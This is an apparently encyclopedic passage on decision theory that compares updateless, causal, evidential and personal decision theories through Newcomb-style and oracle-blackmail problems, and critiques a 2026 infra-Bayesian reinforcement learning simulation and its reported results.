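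But which theory these cases favour depends on which beliefs have to match. Under one definition, the program may work out what the agent would do with a letter without ever sending it or telling her that it might be imaginary. In such problems, procedures that follow the best policy get the best average results, which favours updateless choice. Under a stricter definition, the agent's beliefs must be accurate whenever the program consults her, including when a predictor is only imagining her. If she seems to have a letter, she must then allow for the possibility that she exists only in the prediction. This gives her the information she needs to choose well by her current beliefs, which favours theories that use all the available evidence.

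Neither definition fully vindicates updateless choice. An updateless agent needs suitable starting probabilities, which the problem doesn't supply. Perfect self-knowledge is also too much to demand, because a theory that required it couldn't advise anyone who is still deliberating. Lewis argued that such a person isn't yet sure what she will do, and so must lack knowledge of her beliefs, her desires or the standards of rationality she will follow.

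### Giving everyone the same theory

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing decision theories to testing a drug, where the researcher has to decide what to vary. If she varies only the act in Newcomb's problem and keeps the boxes' contents fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If she varies people's decision theories before the predictor examines them, people whose theories recommend taking one box get the $1 million. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks that someone can favour one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning. The second experiment doesn't favour EDT in general, because when both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both and usually end up as poor as followers of CDT.

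Sjölander gives the second experiment a mathematical form. A policy-maker could promote a decision theory through education, and wants to know which one would make people best off on average. The measure is

E(U(d))

the average utility that would result if everyone followed theory d. Sjölander then makes two assumptions. Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads to.

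Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and as any other theory that leads everyone to the same act. But a new theory, *personal decision theory*, does at least as well as any theory at all. It tells each agent to choose the act under which she expects her own utility would be highest, whereas Sjölander defines CDT as using the average effect on the population. Suppose smoking is better for 60 percent of people and abstaining is better for the other 40 percent, and everyone gets 1 from the option that suits them and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, but if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits them and the average is 1.

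This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first assumption lets followers of personal decision theory know exactly what each act would do to them, while followers of CDT know only averages. Nobody can do better than people who know which option is best for them and take it. Sjölander suspects that some authors already mean the agent's own utility when they write about CDT. If so, much of the advantage comes from better information.

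Oracles can break the second assumption. If a predictor can detect which theory people follow, the theory affects what is in the boxes as well as what people take. Personal decision theory is then no longer guaranteed to be best, and in Newcomb's problem it takes both boxes, as CDT does. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, EDT does better when

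Δ > x/z

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With the usual amounts, Δ has to be above 0.001. Sjölander doesn't discuss threats, but the same condition applies to the oracle's timer. It is better for everyone to follow EDT and pay if this would make a running timer more than a tenth of a percentage point less likely.

Δ can be very different from the oracle's accuracy. Suppose the oracle is 99 percent accurate because it has seen everyone's school records, and people from some schools nearly always pay. If a government now persuades every adult to follow EDT, they will all pay, but the oracle has already read the records and started its timers. So Δ is zero, and people who would have refused each lose $1,000 for nothing. If the oracle instead scans people's brains after the campaign, Δ could be close to 1. The policy-maker can't tell from past accuracy alone which kind of oracle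 it is.

The measure is also suited to choosing a policy for everyone, but not necessarily to deciding what one agent should do. With an error rate of 0.09 percent, a government that wanted to minimise total losses from mechanical blackmail would teach everyone to refuse. The few people who received letters by mistake would each be $999,000 better off if they paid. However, Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently and face a single decision, so it leaves out the benefit that teaching everyone to refuse might make extortion no longer worth attempting.

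### What a simulation can settle

If we judge theories by their results, it may seem natural to program them and let them compete. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did something like this with a learning program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. *Infra-Bayesianism* is an approach for agents that can't give a definite probability to everything. Such an agent considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy whose worst expected result across them is best.

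In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contained $1, and the opaque box contained $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. The predictor read this policy directly and, with accuracy α, predicted one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor predicted one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxed, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 predicted it half the time under any policy. The expected reward is $10 times the probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, plus $1 times the probability that the agent takes both boxes. One-boxing is best if the accuracy is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns an expected $5.50. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the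 corresponding reward.

The test shows that the program works, but it is weak evidence for a theory of rational choice. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was "nothing to be learned". They also told it how the prediction depended on its policy, which CDT does not count as a reason to take one box. The threshold of 0.55 can be calculated from the payoffs without running the program. They describe the agent as outperforming classical decision theories, but they report no runs of CDT or EDT agents in this test. They reason that a CDT agent would take both boxes and that an EDT agent would take one box for the wrong reason, but the reward doesn't depend on an agent's reason for taking one box.

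A simulation of the oracle's timer would have the same limitation. The programmer would have to decide whether changing an agent's theory also changes the prediction, and that choice would largely determine who makes the most money. The program would correctly calculate each agent's earnings, but a causal theorist could accept every figure and still deny that the richer agents had chosen rationally.

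Simulations are more informative when the results are hard to foresee, or when agents may have false beliefs about their surroundings. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, agents repeatedly chose between two options, one of which paid more often. In "risky" worlds, the option that paid more often also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents that began with a definite probability of being in a risky world. These are the results for the Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected reward:

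| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median shortfall from the best possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety, and much worse than one that rightly expected it. These figures could help someone choose a policy without knowing which oracles she would meet, but she would still need to estimate how common the dangerous ones are.
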